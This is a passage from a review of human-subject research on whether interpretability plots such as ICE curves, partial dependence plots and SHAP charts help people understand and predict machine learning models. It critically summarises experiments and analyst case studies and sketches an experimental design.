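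Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi call such explanations leaky, because readers need to know details that the explanation hides to interpret it correctly. When participants wanted information that an explanation didn't contain, they usually made an assumption about how the explanation worked and based their answer on it, rather than concluding that the information was missing.

Seeing more explanations didn't reliably correct these assumptions. The participants next saw the ICE curves beside a counterfactual and a chart of how much each feature had raised or lowered Alex's score. They could have answered every question by combining the three, but they tended to pick a favourite and use the others only to confirm what they already thought. One participant had inferred from the peak of an ICE curve that Alex's number of loans had helped the score, and wrongly took the absence of loans from the counterfactual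 as further support.

### Telling readers what a plot can't show

The interviews suggested that people need to hear why their reading of a plot is wrong and where to find the right answer. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi tested this online with 316 people. Half saw ICE curves, and half saw charts of how much each feature had contributed to an applicant's score. The researchers randomly split each half into three groups. The first group received the explanation with a short note about what it communicates. The second could also question a chatbot, which told them when a question went beyond the explanation and why. The third had a chatbot that did the same and then showed them an explanation that could answer the question.

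Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. For six of them, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of those six questions that people answered correctly.

| Group | ICE curves | Feature contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and short note | 16.4% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot that stated the limits | 34.3% | 49.7% |
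| Chatbot that stated the limits and added a suitable explanation | 60.6% | 65.7% |

Stating the limits roughly doubled the score for ICE curves, and adding a suitable explanation nearly doubled it again. But people with the full chatbot still read too much into the curves about four times in ten.

The chatbots probably didn't raise these scores only by teaching people to answer "cannot tell" more often, because ICE readers who had used the full chatbot also scored 13.4 percentage points higher than the first group on the questions that the curves could answer. Practice may also have contributed. The chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants, which took over six minutes on average. The two chatbot groups spent similar amounts of time, so the comparison between them is fairer. Everyone took the test straight after the practice, so the results don't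 show how long the improvement lasts.

In this experiment, any group that received a second explanation was also told the limits of the first. So the evidence that a second explanation isn't enough by itself comes from the nine interviews.

Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) had earlier proposed a way to choose pairs of explanations in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*. The second explanation should supply information that readers are likely to infer wrongly from the first. It should repeat little of the first, but share enough with it for readers to connect the two. For a partial dependence plot (PDP), the missing information includes interactions and effects on individual cases. They didn't test this framework on people. The later experiment supports the general idea of pairing, but it didn't compare different pairs or include a PDP.

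Statisticians often recommend drawing ICE curves alongside a PDP. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) advises this so that readers can see whether the average hides opposite effects. The advice is statistically sound, but the interviews suggest that readers may also misread the ICE curves.

Another proposal is to show how uncertain a curve is. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that a PDP leaves out uncertainty and suggests adding confidence intervals, which an analyst can estimate by recalculating the curve on many random resamples of the data. Plots can also show how much data lies behind each part, as Burnell and colleagues do by varying the opacity of their grid cells. The arguments for both displays are statistical and don't show that readers will notice the extra marks or interpret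 them correctly.

### Simplifying shape plots

In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) aimed to measure and reduce the effort of reading shape plots. They expected confidence bands to make a plot harder to read by adding two more lines, but they didn't test this.

Their measure counts visual chunks, which are the stretches of a curve between its turning points. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has two turning points and three chunks. They give the total load of a set of plots as proportional to

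chunks in curved graphs + 1.83 × number of straight-line graphs + 0.69 × number of lollipops.

A lollipop is a dot on a stalk, and its position gives the slope of a straight-line effect. Several lollipops fit on one chart, which saves space.

The weights come from a study of 305 people, who each tried to memorise one set of plots while the researchers timed them. People took longer over sets with more graphs. But the study gives little support for counting chunks. Among sets with the same number of curved graphs, more chunks went with slightly shorter reading times. The number of chunks mostly rose with the number of graphs, so the study couldn't separate their effects well. The published weight for lollipops doesn't match the regression behind it, whose coefficients give about 1.2, which is still lower than the weight for a straight-line graph.

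The COGAM method builds many versions of an additive model by smoothing some curves, straightening others and dropping the least useful features. A designer can choose among them to balance accuracy against reading effort. For Boston house prices, one version was about as accurate as the full additive model and took about as little effort to read as a sparse linear model, which uses only straight-line effects and leaves out weak features. But on one of the four data sets that Abdul and colleagues tried, the simpler versions were less accurate.

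In the main experiment, 398 people each studied the plots of one of these three Boston models. They drew some of the effects from memory, then answered questions with the plots in view again. A typical question was how much the predicted price would change if a feature rose from one value to another.

| | Sparse linear model | COGAM | Full additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | Shorter | Shorter | Longest |
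| Drawing effects from memory | Better | Better | Worst |
| Calculating changes with the plots in view | Least accurate | In between | Most accurate |

The simpler plots were quicker to read and easier to remember, but people made larger errors when they used them to calculate a change. A reader can calculate a change from a curve by subtracting one height from another, but with a lollipop they have to multiply the slope by the change in the feature, and one participant complained of "doing a large portion of the math". The best plot therefore depends on whether people will be able to look at it when they need it.

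These results come from people who read graphs unusually well. They had to score at least 80% on a graph-reading test to take part, and only about one in five of those who attempted the survey qualified. Other people could have more difficulty.

### Peaks, troughs and mental effort

In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) looked for a simple way to predict how demanding a shape plot seems. They collected 144 plots from three types of additive model and removed the labels, so that only the shape of the curve could affect the ratings. Each of 57 people rated 32 plots for mental effort on a scale from 1 to 9, so every plot received at least 12 ratings.

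The best predictor was the number of kinks, meaning peaks and troughs:

perceived effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks).

The formula accounts for 86.4% of the variance in the plots' average ratings. A version without the logarithm accounts for 73.2%, because extra kinks matter less when a curve already has many. In the formula, the first kink adds nearly one point to the rating, and the twelfth adds about a tenth of a point. A formula that uses visual chunks instead of kinks, on the same logarithmic scale, accounts for 85.7% of the variance.

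The choice of model can greatly change the predicted rating. Three models' curves for the same feature had 4, 6 and 50 kinks, which gives predicted ratings of 3.9, 4.4 and 7.1. Kruschel and colleagues suggest that developers could use the formula to compare models without recruiting people to rate the plots.

The formula predicts average ratings better than individual judgements. When people chose which of two plots took more effort, the formula matched their choice 75% of the time and contradicted it 16% of the time. In the remaining cases, the two plots had equal numbers of kinks. Picking the plot with the higher average rating matched only slightly more of the choices (80%), so people differ in what they find demanding.

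Finding a plot easy to read also doesn't mean reading it correctly. In a preliminary analysis, Kruschel and colleagues found that more people misread values from the plots that their formula rated as more demanding. That makes the number of kinks a plausible warning sign for this kind of error. It wouldn't help identify plots that people over-read, since people found decision surfaces easy and still drew unsupported conclusions from them. Effort ratings also don't always reflect differences in difficulty. In the COGAM experiment, people rated all three models' plots similarly for mental effort, even though they took longer over the full additive model's plots and remembered them less well.

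A developer who chooses a model for its smooth curves may also lose accuracy. If the risk of a disease jumps at a certain age, a model with a smooth curve will be easier to read but wrong near the jump.

### Reading a plot and predicting a model

Someone who can't tell which way a curve slopes can't use it to predict the model's behaviour, so a wrong answer to a comprehension question shows an obstacle to prediction. A right answer is weaker evidence that someone can predict well, because the researcher has usually chosen the relevant plot and the answer can be read directly from it. To predict a new case, people may have to decide which plots matter, combine several of them and allow for features that aren't on any axis.

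Comprehension scores also don't show how much the plot helped. Many people would guess that paying bills on time raises a credit score, so they could answer a question about the direction of that curve without looking at it. None of these experiments had a group that answered the same questions without seeing any explanation.

A reader can even fail a comprehension test and still predict the model's output correctly. For example, a reader might see one flat's ICE curve from the rent model and assume that an extra bedroom would add the same amount to any other flat's rent. This would count as an error on a comprehension test, because one flat's curve can't establish it. But the prediction would be right every time, since the rent model is additive. For the earlier model 2*ab*, the same assumption would give the wrong direction half the time. To find out whether a plot helps people predict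 a model's output, a researcher needs to test forward or counterfactual simulation.

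## Experiments on whether people can predict a model's behaviour

People form expectations about a model without any plot, often from a few of its answers. A plot is useful for prediction only if it improves on those expectations.

### What people infer from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people judge a language model's chances of answering a question correctly after seeing it answer a different one. They call the rule behind these judgements the human generalization function.

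It matters because people choose what to use a model for. A benchmark has a fixed mix of questions. If *p*(*x*) is the share of question *x* in that mix, and *t*(*x*) is 1 when the model answers it correctly and 0 when it doesn't, then

benchmark score = Σ *p*(*x*) *t*(*x*).

In everyday use, the mix depends on what people think the model can do. If *h*(*x*) is the share of question *x* among those that people choose to give this particular model, then

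performance in use = Σ *h*(*x*) *t*(*x*).

A better model gets more questions right, but it may also lead people to ask questions that it gets wrong. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. After a few tries, they realise that the first model can do only arithmetic and give it only the 100 arithmetic questions, which it answers correctly. They assume that the second model can do all kinds of mathematics and give it all 300 questions, and it gets 100 wrong.

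| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test with all three kinds | 33% | 67% |
| Questions the user gives it | 100 | 300 |
| Correct answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy in use | 100% | 67% |

The second model still gives more correct answers, so the user is worse off with it only if its mistakes do enough harm to outweigh them. If each mistake cancels out the benefit of two correct answers, the user gains nothing from the second model. A chart of its success rate for each kind of mathematics would have shown the user which questions not to give it.

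Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how people generalise about a language model from one of its answers. People first estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's estimate for the other, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were more likely to have an effect. They trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would revise their estimates. It reached an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a formula based only on whether the first answer was right. People therefore generalise in fairly consistent ways. BERT also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often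 after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

Vafa and colleagues then used BERT to estimate what people would believe about eight real models after seeing one answer. They compared these beliefs with the models' actual results. If *b* is the believed chance of success, the score for a question is

*b* if the model answers correctly, and *α*(1 − *b*) if it doesn't.

The weight *α* reflects how bad a mistake is. Someone who weighs mistakes this way should use the model only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*), which is 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99. The table shows the scores of four of the models, scaled so that perfect beliefs would score 1.

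| Threshold for using the model | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose for them, because people become overconfident.

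The evidence for this reversal is fairly weak. At the 99% threshold, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model got wrong. GPT-4's 0.379 means people would have given it a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, and the figure for Alpaca is only one or two percentage points lower. The comparison uses 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs are BERT's estimates. Nobody in the survey had to decide whether to use a model. People have had much more experience with language models since the survey, which may have changed how they generalise.

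The stronger finding is that people's beliefs predicted the mistakes of all these models poorly. In one example, Llama-2 70B answered an economics question correctly but got a simple sum wrong. A plot of success by subject might help people anticipate that kind of failure. In another example, the model correctly tracked which positions three football players had swapped, then failed on an almost identical question. A plot wouldn't help people anticipate that failure, because both questions would fall in the same cell.

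### Whether explanations improve predictions

Hase and Bansal measured how much five kinds of explanation improved people's predictions of a model's behaviour. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students gave 2,166 responses in total, and some took the test twice with different material.

One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a model's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases without looking back at the examples. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the model's output for the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case and the model's output for it, then predicted the model's output for a version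 of the case that a program had edited. They then repeated this with an explanation of the original output in view.

The five explanations were:

- LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour around one case. Students saw the five main features and their weights.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as "the review contains this word", under which the model's prediction would probably stay the same.
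- Prototype shows a similar known case, along with the features that make it similar. It works only with a model that classifies cases by their similarity to known ones.
- Decision Boundary lists a series of edits that would change the prediction. It isn't a plot, despite its name.
- Composite combines the other four.

The table gives students' average accuracy before the explanations and the change afterwards, in percentage points. The first two columns of results and the last two divide the same responses in different ways.

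| | Film reviews | Census data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the changes for LIME on census data and Prototype in the counterfactual test were statistically significant, out of 20. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% level, about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation worked. The margins of error were roughly 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a useful improvement.

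Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but the students also had more practice by the second test. A group that repeated the test without explanations would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice.

Students' ratings of the explanations also didn't reliably indicate which ones helped them predict the model's behaviour. They rated Composite among the best, although it didn't clearly improve their predictions. In the counterfactual test, the researchers found no evidence that students predicted better when they rated an explanation higher.

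Two of the film reviews show how an explanation of one case can help or mislead. One review said that a film "pretty much sucks" but has a funny moment or two. LIME gave large positive weights to "funny" and "moment", and the edit left those words in place. Five of the six students who saw LIME or Prototype correctly predicted that the model would still classify the review as positive, up from three before they saw the explanation. In another review, the edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, which changed the model's prediction to negative. LIME had given all three of the original words tiny weights, so its explanation gave students little reason to expect that changing them would matter. Only seven of 13 responses were correct after students had seen the various explanations.

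Memory may also have limited the results. Some students said that during the forward test they found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples. A person using a plot could normally keep it in view.

### Changing an output and predicting it

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave people much more opportunity to explore. Their models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people can do only slightly better than chance. Each of 173 participants guessed a model's verdict on a review, then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence. They saw the model's new output after each edit. Most groups also saw explanations on the training reviews, but control groups did not. No group saw explanations on the test reviews.

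No explanation clearly improved people's guesses. For a model based on BERT, the control group guessed 57.1% of the verdicts correctly, and the groups with explanations scored between 55.7% and 60.5%. Even people shown the weights of a simple linear model did little better than that model's control group, guessing 54.5% correctly compared with 53.1%.

However, one explanation made people much better at changing the output. The researchers trained a linear model to imitate the BERT-based model, then showed people the 20 words that counted most towards each verdict, along with highlights in the text. On the test reviews, these people reversed the verdict 31.6% of the time, compared with 12.4% in the control group. They reduced the model's confidence by an average of 23.6 percentage points, compared with 9.2 in the control group. Yet they guessed only 55.7% of the original verdicts correctly.

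Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations without understanding how they combine. A person who knows some of the words that push the model towards a verdict of "genuine" can use them to shift a review in that direction, but guessing the verdict requires weighing all the words together and knowing the model's threshold. Similarly, a single curve shows a reader which way to change one feature but not what the others contribute.

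### Two coefficients or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest evidence that showing people how a model works can help them predict its behaviour. Its four experiments, with 3,800 people in total, used linear models that estimated the prices of New York apartments. A linear model is additive, so its coefficients contain the same information as a complete set of straight-line shape plots.

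In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups used a model with either two or eight features and its coefficients either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. The two-feature model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, but everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. The two models' rounded predictions were the same for all the ordinary apartments in the test, so differences between the four groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

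People first saw 10 apartments with the model's predictions and the actual prices. For each of 12 new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients guessed its predictions most accurately. The reported test statistic implies that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than the other three groups'. In a second experiment, 750 new people did the same task with prices closer to the US average, and the difference was about 1.0 standard deviation.

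Coefficients helped only when there were few of them. People who saw all eight made larger errors than any other group that had a model, including the groups that saw no coefficients. They could have calculated the prediction exactly, but only by doing eight multiplications and adding the results. The pattern appeared in both experiments, but neither was designed to test it, because the researchers looked for it only after the fourth experiment.

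### Catching the model's mistakes

Being able to predict the model's estimates didn't help people notice when the model was wrong. The last two apartments in the test had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The more extreme one, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimates for both apartments were far too high.

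For that apartment, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's overestimate than people who couldn't. The same happened in the second experiment. For the less extreme apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups showed no statistically significant difference in how far they moved from the model's estimate. But that apartment had a real sale price, and people who saw the coefficients made larger errors in estimating it than people who didn't, while people without a model came closest.

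Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. Two more experiments supported this. When people estimated every price before they saw the model, those shown the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When people saw a note that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients almost disappeared.

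People need to know the model's rule to predict its estimates, but to catch its mistakes they need to know something the rule leaves out, such as the fact that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom apartment. A partial dependence plot (PDP) of this model would show the estimated price rising with each bathroom, without any sign that the estimate was wrong. A grid of the model's errors by number of bedrooms and bathrooms could show the problem if the data included enough one-bedroom apartments with three bathrooms.

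On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature model's coefficients followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing how it worked. People with a model estimated prices better than those without one, but would have done better still by copying its predictions.

### Tests that come closest to the standard plots

None of these experiments showed people a curve or a grid. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues gave people the information from an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve in words. For example, they told participants that changing a person's investment outcome to a major gain would switch a model's prediction to an income above $50,000.

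This was one of several explanations that everyone in the study could see. One group received them all in a fixed report, while the other chose questions from a menu and read the answers in a chat window. Both groups then predicted the model's output for ten people without any help. The chat group did better. Based on the published test statistic, a randomly chosen member of the chat group had about a 65% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen member of the report group.

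The experiment supports letting people choose their explanations, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ICE information. People in the chat group who asked more questions about individual features tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.51, but they may simply have been more motivated. Both the highest and the lowest scorers rated the ICE-style answers as the least useful.

The main result is based on only 107 of the 200 participants. The analysis excluded, among others, people who had justified a final answer with a feature that the researchers had made up and that had no effect. The type of explanation could have influenced who made that mistake, so excluding those people may have biased the comparison.

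The closest test of shape plots is the COGAM experiment by Abdul and colleagues, in which people calculated how a predicted house price would change. This is a form of counterfactual simulation, but every group had plots.

Two studies of game-playing agents tested whether people could follow a displayed policy (a rule for choosing actions). Both belong to a line of work that began with SILVER, a method for turning an agent's behaviour into a simpler rule. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) tested 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, and *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) tested 50 people.

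In both studies, participants saw situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man and a decision tree that imitated the agent, and worked out which action the tree would choose. Neither study showed them a map or a curve of the agent's behaviour. Each had only four questions and no comparison group, so neither can show whether the tree helped.

The task was also closer to following instructions than to predicting an agent. At each branch, a participant compared a number with a threshold and went left or right. The numbers came from a neural network and had no everyday meaning, so people couldn't use what they knew about the game. The researchers also marked answers against the tree's action rather than the agent's, and the two can often differ. For another game, Qian and Zhao built a tree that matched its agent's action in only 54.7% of situations, so someone who followed it perfectly would predict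 the agent correctly only about half the time.

The *ReShap* study may not have tested the tree printed in its paper. Its four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands. These values fit a different tree, in Qian and Zhao's paper, that splits on those features. The path that Qian and colleagues trace through the tree in the *ReShap* paper uses features 13, 7 and 11, with thresholds of about 20 or less.

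None of these studies randomly assigned some people to see a PDP, ICE curve, shape plot, policy map or characteristic grid and others to see no plot, and then scored their predictions. None tested a plot of a language model's successes and failures. Vafa and colleagues recommend research on interfaces that help people understand where a model performs well, but their survey didn't include such an interface.

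### An experiment to compare a grid with simpler displays

A direct test would show people the same results in different forms and score their predictions on tasks they hadn't seen. Suppose a language model answers 1,800 questions about documents. The researchers label each question by the length of the document and the number of separate facts the answer requires. Each feature has three levels, which gives nine combinations of 200 questions each. The researchers randomly set aside half of the questions in each combination for the test and use the rest to make three displays.

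| Group | What people see |
|---|---|
| Average | The model's overall success rate |
| Examples | The overall rate and 36 questions, four from each combination, marked right or wrong |
| Grid | The overall rate and a grid with the success rate and number of questions in each combination |

Each person would see one display, chosen at random, and keep it in view while estimating the model's chance of success on 36 of the questions set aside. The researchers would score the estimates by mean squared error, as in the tests of the navigation agents. They should keep the normal mix of successes and failures within each combination, because balancing them, as Hase and Bansal did, would make the success rates on the grid wrong for the test questions.

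The researchers should also calculate how well a computer could predict the same results from the overall rate alone and from the grid. This separates how informative the features are from how well people use them. For the first self-driving car, always forecasting the overall success rate of 62.5% gives a mean squared error of 0.234, while forecasting the rate in each cell gives 0.063. A person whose error was 0.148 would have achieved half of the possible improvement. For the second car, both methods give 0.234, so the grid couldn't improve anyone's forecasts.

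The grid summarises 900 results, while the examples group sees only 36, so people shown the grid might predict better only because they have more data. At a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 25 percentage points with four questions per cell and 5 with 100. Adding a group that sees a grid made from the same 36 questions would show how much the format itself matters.

The result could also depend on whether people can find the right cell in the grid, which requires judging how long the document is and how many facts the answer needs. Half of each group could be told both for each test question, while the other half worked them out. If the grid helped only the people who were told, the difficulty would be in classifying the questions rather than reading the grid.

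At least one model in the experiment should have a success rate that doesn't depend on either feature. Its grid would still look slightly uneven by chance, and people might read a pattern into it, just as they drew unsupported conclusions from decision surfaces. Another group could see a radial profile of 18 abilities. People had trouble with eight coefficients, which suggests they would find it hard to combine 18 numbers, but this would need to be tested.

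The experiment would need about 175 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a difference three times as large for the two-feature model.

Finally, people should choose which questions to give the model, since good estimates don't guarantee good choices. They could gain one point for each success and lose three for each failure, so that using the model would raise their expected score only when its chance of success was above 75%. Their total score would measure how well the model performs on the questions people choose to give it, which Vafa and colleagues could only estimate.

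## How analysts use these plots in practice

Analysts at work decide for themselves what to plot, how to interpret it and when they have seen enough, whereas in an experiment the researcher chooses the plot and asks a question about it. Researchers have studied how analysts make these decisions by watching them use interpretability tools, which are programs that produce plots and other explanations of a model, and by collecting accounts of what the analysts found.

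### From one case to an average curve

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google program that lets people explore a model without writing code. It needs only the trained model and some data.

The running example compares a neural network with a linear model. Both use census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The tool plots each person as a point, with one model's score on each axis. People who get similar scores from both models lie near the diagonal, so the analyst picks someone far from it. The linear model predicts a high income for this person, but the neural network's score is only 0.336.

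The analyst then edits the person's record, raising their capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000. This lifts the network's score to 0.991 and reverses its prediction. The tool can also find the most similar person in the data for whom the network predicts a high income. This person is slightly younger, works longer hours and, surprisingly, has no capital gains.

To explain the surprise, the analyst uses the tool to plot both models' scores with the first person's capital gains set to 10 evenly spaced values across the whole range. The linear model's score keeps rising as gains increase, while the network's is high for zero gains, lower for small gains and high again for large ones. Wexler and colleagues call this a partial dependence plot (PDP), but it describes one person, so it is an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The tool's "global" version is the usual PDP. The analyst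 can compare the two to see whether the chosen person is typical.

The default settings could miss this dip. Capital gains in the data go up to about $100,000, so 10 evenly spaced points are about $11,000 apart, and $3,411 falls between the first two. The analyst can narrow the range but needs a reason to look there, which in this example comes from the similar person with no capital gains.

### What the What-If Tool's users found

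Wexler and colleagues describe three cases of people using the tool on their own models.

In the first, a researcher at a large technology company examined a model that was already in use. The researcher edited some cases by hand, then looked at their curves. One feature that the researcher had expected to matter a lot had a completely flat curve in every case. A bug was stopping the feature from reaching the model, and nobody had noticed for some time. The individual curves were useful because opposite effects in different cases can average out to a flat PDP.

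In one case, a software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicted a patient's next health measurement from an earlier one. The first version almost always predicted higher values than the second. The engineer plotted its training data and found that the code had swapped the first and last measurements. The usual accuracy scores had looked reasonable because the test data contained the same mistake.

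In the third example, students at MIT trained a linear model on records of police stops in Boston to predict whether officers would search or frisk the person. As the students expected, age, gender and race mattered. They hadn't planned to study the officers, but when they looked up the most similar case with the opposite prediction, the only important difference was often the officer's ID.

Only the first discovery came directly from a response curve. The engineer used scatterplots, and the students got their main clue from comparing similar cases.

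The tool's developers chose these cases, so they show that the tool can reveal serious faults but not how often it does. More than 80 people tried the tool in company studies and workshops. Many users had never seen a PDP before, so the developers added a lot of explanation to the program.

### Faults that data scientists missed

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then built six such problems into a task with census data and watched 11 data scientists from a large technology company work on it, so they could count how many of the problems they missed. Six participants used an additive model and its shape plots. The other five used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features, with plots of each feature's share against its value.

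| Planted problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| For 10% of people with high incomes, the age was replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| The data came from 1994 and might not fit current incomes | 10 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two features both recorded education, so each looked less important | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
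| Twenty wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

On average, people noticed about two and a half of the six problems, even though a question directed them to each one and any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing it. They still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

The false ages made the predicted chance of a high income jump at age 38. One participant noticed the jump and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it." Another found that averages in the data agreed with the SHAP plot and concluded that nothing was wrong. This check couldn't reveal the problem, because the false ages were in the data too. Several participants trusted the tools partly because they were public and widely used. Two others, by contrast, made little use of the tools.

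Kaur, Nori and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw explanations altered so that the least important features appeared as the most important, both in the feature rankings and in the explanations of single predictions. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready to deploy as the others did. Few people in any group mentioned being suspicious, and about two thirds of all participants rated the model as ready to deploy.

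The survey also asked what the axes meant. For the one-feature plots, only 1.9% accurately explained the axis that shows a feature's contribution, and another 7.5% gave a partly correct answer. Of the rest, about half repeated the label and half got it wrong, often mistaking the contribution for the model's prediction. People who used the additive model's plots answered questions more accurately and with less effort than those who answered the same questions using SHAP's. More experienced people read the plots better and were less willing to deploy the model.

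Neither study shows how people treat data they know well. An analyst who had filled in the missing ages might immediately recognise the jump at 38.

### When analysts stop looking

A plot can make an analysis shorter without making it better. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 people who work with machine learning a notebook of code and questions about a data set and model. One group had no interpretability tool, two had static plots from either an additive model or SHAP, and two had interactive tools, including the What-If Tool.

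The groups with static plots spent about a fifth as much time on the task as the group without a tool, and their answers were 17% less accurate. People who used interactive tools also settled for inaccurate answers and found the work more demanding, although the researchers had hoped these tools would encourage people to think more carefully.

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues explain this by satisficing, which means accepting the first answer that seems good enough. In their example, a model predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger on the Titanic would survive, and an analyst has to find a change that would reverse the prediction. Changing the age to 70 seems plausible, because the predicted chance of survival generally falls with age. But the model would still predict survival, because first-class passengers had a better chance. The analyst could find this out by running the model on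 the edited case, but has little reason to after finding a plausible answer.

This experiment comes closer than the earlier ones to comparing plots with no plots, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a single curve. The static tools also ranked the features and explained individual predictions, and the group without a tool could do its own analysis. The result suggests that people relied on the explanations instead of doing analysis that would have helped them more.

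People may also stop for different reasons depending on their experience. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 experts and 11 novices explore data about the Titanic with SHAP plots. The novices examined all the plots and let them guide the analysis, so they risked relying on them too much. The experts formed hypotheses first and skimmed the plots to test those hypotheses, at the risk of missing anything they hadn't thought of.

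The novices then answered 80.9% of the questions about the data and model correctly, compared with 74.2% for the experts. The difference is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The researchers classified participants mainly by their scores on a test of AI knowledge. All the participants were 30 or younger, so the "experts" had not had long careers.

### What a high task success rate means

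*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) added partial dependence plots (PDPs) and two other kinds of explanation to DashAI, a platform for training models without programming. Ten novices and 10 experts tested it using a model that predicted whether customers would leave a company. At least 80% of participants succeeded at each task that involved explanations, and 90% succeeded at producing and analysing a PDP.

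To succeed, a participant had to display the plot and interpret it aloud. The published criterion doesn't require the interpretation to be correct. Participants had also just watched a video on how to interpret each kind of plot. The result is good evidence that people can find and use the feature, but weaker evidence that they can read the curve correctly.

The sample was also smaller than it seems, because only half of the participants did the PDP task separately. The rest analysed all three explanations together. A success rate of 90% therefore probably means nine people out of 10, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%.

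Participants generally agreed that they could predict the system's behaviour and felt confident about relying on it. Abarca and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved both their ability to predict and their confidence. But participants gave these answers only after using the explanations, and no group worked without them, so the study can't show an improvement. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to predict an output.

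### Asking where a model fails

With the tools described so far, the analyst chooses a feature and looks for something odd in the plot. *Task Me Anything* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers models that answer questions about images and videos. Here the analyst instead asks where a model does badly, and the system searches for the answer.

Their program can generate more than 750 million questions with known answers. It builds them from features such as the type of object, its colour, its position and whether it is rotating. An analyst can ask for:

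- the 10 colours that a model recognises worst
- every object-recognition task on which two models both score below 30%
- the kinds of task on which one model beats another by a given margin
- the actions that a model recognises much worse than its own average.

Testing everything would take too long, so the system tests a sample, fits a second model that predicts success from a task's features, and uses the predictions to choose what to test next. In searches for a model's best or worst tasks, this method found 71% of the right ones, compared with 42% for a random sample of the same size. It was much less reliable for questions with a threshold, where more than half of the results it returned were wrong.

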